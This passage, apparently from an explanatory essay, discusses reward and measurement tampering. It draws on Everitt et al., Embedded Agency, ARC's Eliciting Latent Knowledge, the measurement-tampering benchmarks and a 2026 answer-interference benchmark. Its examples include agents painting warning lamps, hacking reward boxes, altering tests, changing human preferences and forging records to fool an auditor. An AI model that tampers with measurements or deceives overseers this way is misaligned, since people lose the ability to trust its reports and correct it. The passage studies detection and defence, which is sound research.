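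This is a worst case. By its own beliefs, the second agent has already chosen the policy with the highest expected true reward. The risk depends on how probable the bad worlds are. But the theorem shows that even an agent that cares about true reward still needs evidence about which sensors are reliable.

Cross-checking can give an agent evidence that its reward sensor is faulty. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so it has nothing to compare a faulty reading with. A robot whose reward sensor is faulty in the shower would do better if it could also learn about showers while in the kitchen, for example by asking someone.

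Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, where at most one state corrupts observations. If an agent sees a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, the true rewards could still both be 0 or both be 1. But if the agent can see both rewards from each state, and from both it sees 0 for the first and 1 for the second, it can be sure those are the true rewards, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt.

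Suppose at most q states are corrupt. An agent that can reach every state will learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, most of which must then be uncorrupted. Everitt and colleagues think that stories about human values, or careful human evaluations in the laboratory, could meet this condition. An agent that learns only by watching what a person does nearby often couldn't, because it sees too little about distant states.

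The theorem assumes that honest observations are exact, which is not true of the leak lamp, and that the limit q holds whatever the agent does. Suppose a controller watches three independent lamps and loses 100 whenever most of them are red. Its expected loss is about 10.4, which it can avoid by painting two lamps, at a loss of 2. Cross-checking protects an agent that wants to know about the pipe, but if the agent values the readings themselves, extra lamps only increase the number it must tamper with.

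If no second source is available, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent choose at random among many states with high observed rewards, instead of choosing the state with the highest. With this method, called quantilisation, the agent gives up some reward to lower the risk of settling in a state where the sensor is broken. It works when good states greatly outnumber corrupted ones. In their simplest setting, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupted, the average loss is at most about 0.06 per step.

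### Finding the outcome inside a learned model

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, presents a case for preventing tampering by making utility depend on outcomes. If an agent wants a high output from a box that issues rewards, it has a reason to hack the box, even if the box punishes hacking. If the agent instead uses the box as it now is to score each predicted future, the plan to hack the box also gets a low score. The survey reports that this change eliminates the problem, while many other defences fail.

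Designers must still specify the outcome. A learned model may contain thousands of internal variables, none of them labelled "leak". Suppose the controller's designers look for the variable that best matches their records of leaks, which they compiled from the lamp. A variable that tracks the lamp's colour will match the records perfectly, while one that tracks the pipe will match only 94.5% of the time. The designers would pick the lamp variable, and their "utility over outcomes" would again be utility over readings. Records from crews that opened the pipe would lead them to the right variable, as long as the crews rarely made mistakes.

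*Embedded Agency* raises the same concern about agents that try to learn what humans want. Such an agent has to identify humans in its model, and object recognition that is only good on average could lead it back to wireheading. Even if the agent identified humans correctly, it might find it easier to change their preferences than to satisfy them, for example by giving people a drug that makes them want only the drug.

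Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study how a person could get this information out of a model. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They start with a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted sensor readings look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model must account for the tampering to predict the pictures correctly, but the pictures don't show the tampering. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

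An obvious approach is to train a second program, the reporter, to answer questions using the first model's internal state. Two kinds of reporter could do well in training. A direct translator answers from the model's information about the pipe, while a human simulator answers as a person who saw only the sensors would. Both give the same answers wherever people can judge the pipe correctly from the sensors, so rewarding correct answers in those cases doesn't favour the direct translator. If the lamp had been secretly painted, the direct translator would report a leak probability of 0.1, and the human simulator would report 0.012.

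ARC's *ELK prize results* considers separating translators from human simulators by rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict. A human simulator should be easy to predict, because it gives the same answer whenever the pictures look the same. But a reporter could use the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the pictures, then describe it. Its answers would vary as much as a translator's without giving any more information about the pipe. This strategy could also be easier to learn than translation.

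Even if the designers find the right variable, the model may be wrong about how actions affect it. Suppose the controller has painted the lamp in several plants and never opened a pipe. Two hypotheses fit its records equally well, since both predict a green lamp. Either paint only hides leaks, or it somehow prevents them. If the controller gives the second hypothesis probability w, it expects a loss of

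1 + (1 − w) × 10

after painting. This is lower than 5.05 if w is above about 0.6. Such a controller cares only about leaks and has a consistent model, so it passes the earlier test, but it still paints the lamp and counts every green reading as consistent with success.

That hypothesis is implausible for paint, but more plausible for an action with a less obvious effect, such as flushing the line between the pipe and the sensor, which might clear a small leak or merely block the sensor. The controller's beliefs may also discourage it from checking. At w = 0.6 it puts the probability of a leak after painting at 0.04, so an inspection is worth only 2.8 to the present decision. If inspections cost 5, it will not inspect unless it also counts the benefit to later decisions.

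### Measurement tampering in AI systems

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. If a model predicts that the cameras will keep showing the diamond, we need to know whether it expects the diamond to stay or expects someone to tamper with the cameras.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns a similar scenario into a test for language models. It defines measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. For instance, a program that learns to write code might alter the tests that check its work instead of completing the task.

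In one of their four datasets, the vault is a list in a short Python program, and the list starts with a diamond object in it. Code written for a "robber" and a "protector" then changes the list. The three measurements taken afterward are the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber removes the diamond, but all three measurements still suggest a diamond because a rock of equal hardness remains and the protector has rewritten the functions for shine and description.

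Roger and colleagues gave the detection methods 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones without the true answers. In 40% of the untrusted examples, all three measurements were positive and the diamond was there. In another 10%, all three were positive but the diamond was gone, so three positive measurements were wrong a fifth of the time. Extra measurements help little if one cause can make them all wrong, as with lamps on a shorted panel.

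For another dataset, GPT-4, a language model, wrote stories about an AI with a profit target. In some, the AI forges a bank website and transaction records to convince an auditor that it has met the target. GPT-4 also generated the auditor's findings and the answers treated as true, so this dataset tests whether a method can recover GPT-4's labels for a story.

Detection methods are scored by how often they rate a real success above a fake one, which guessing would do half the time. On most of the datasets, Roger and colleagues' methods beat simple baselines but did not reach the maximum performance. The researchers built the tampering into the datasets rather than training a system to tamper, so the results measure how well the methods detect tampering, not how often AI systems attempt it.

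*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) tests whether language models report interference with their answers, in the hope that a model's own information about tampering can expose it. The researchers changed words in the answers of 19 models while the models were still writing. In all 19, surprisal rose after the change, which means that the models gave lower probabilities to the words that followed. Yet the models almost never reported that someone had altered their answers. Most often the answer went off course, and sometimes the model corrected it without comment. Models that did mention the oddity explained it as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. Larger models were not clearly better at noticing.

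The researchers did the tampering, so the experiment doesn't measure whether models falsify their own measurements. It does show that a model's answer can omit something reflected in its probabilities, which is the gap Christiano and colleagues worry about. But surprisal may rise only because the text has become harder to continue, so the rise doesn't show that the model contained the information "someone changed my answer". If the model lacked that information, no reporter could have extracted it.
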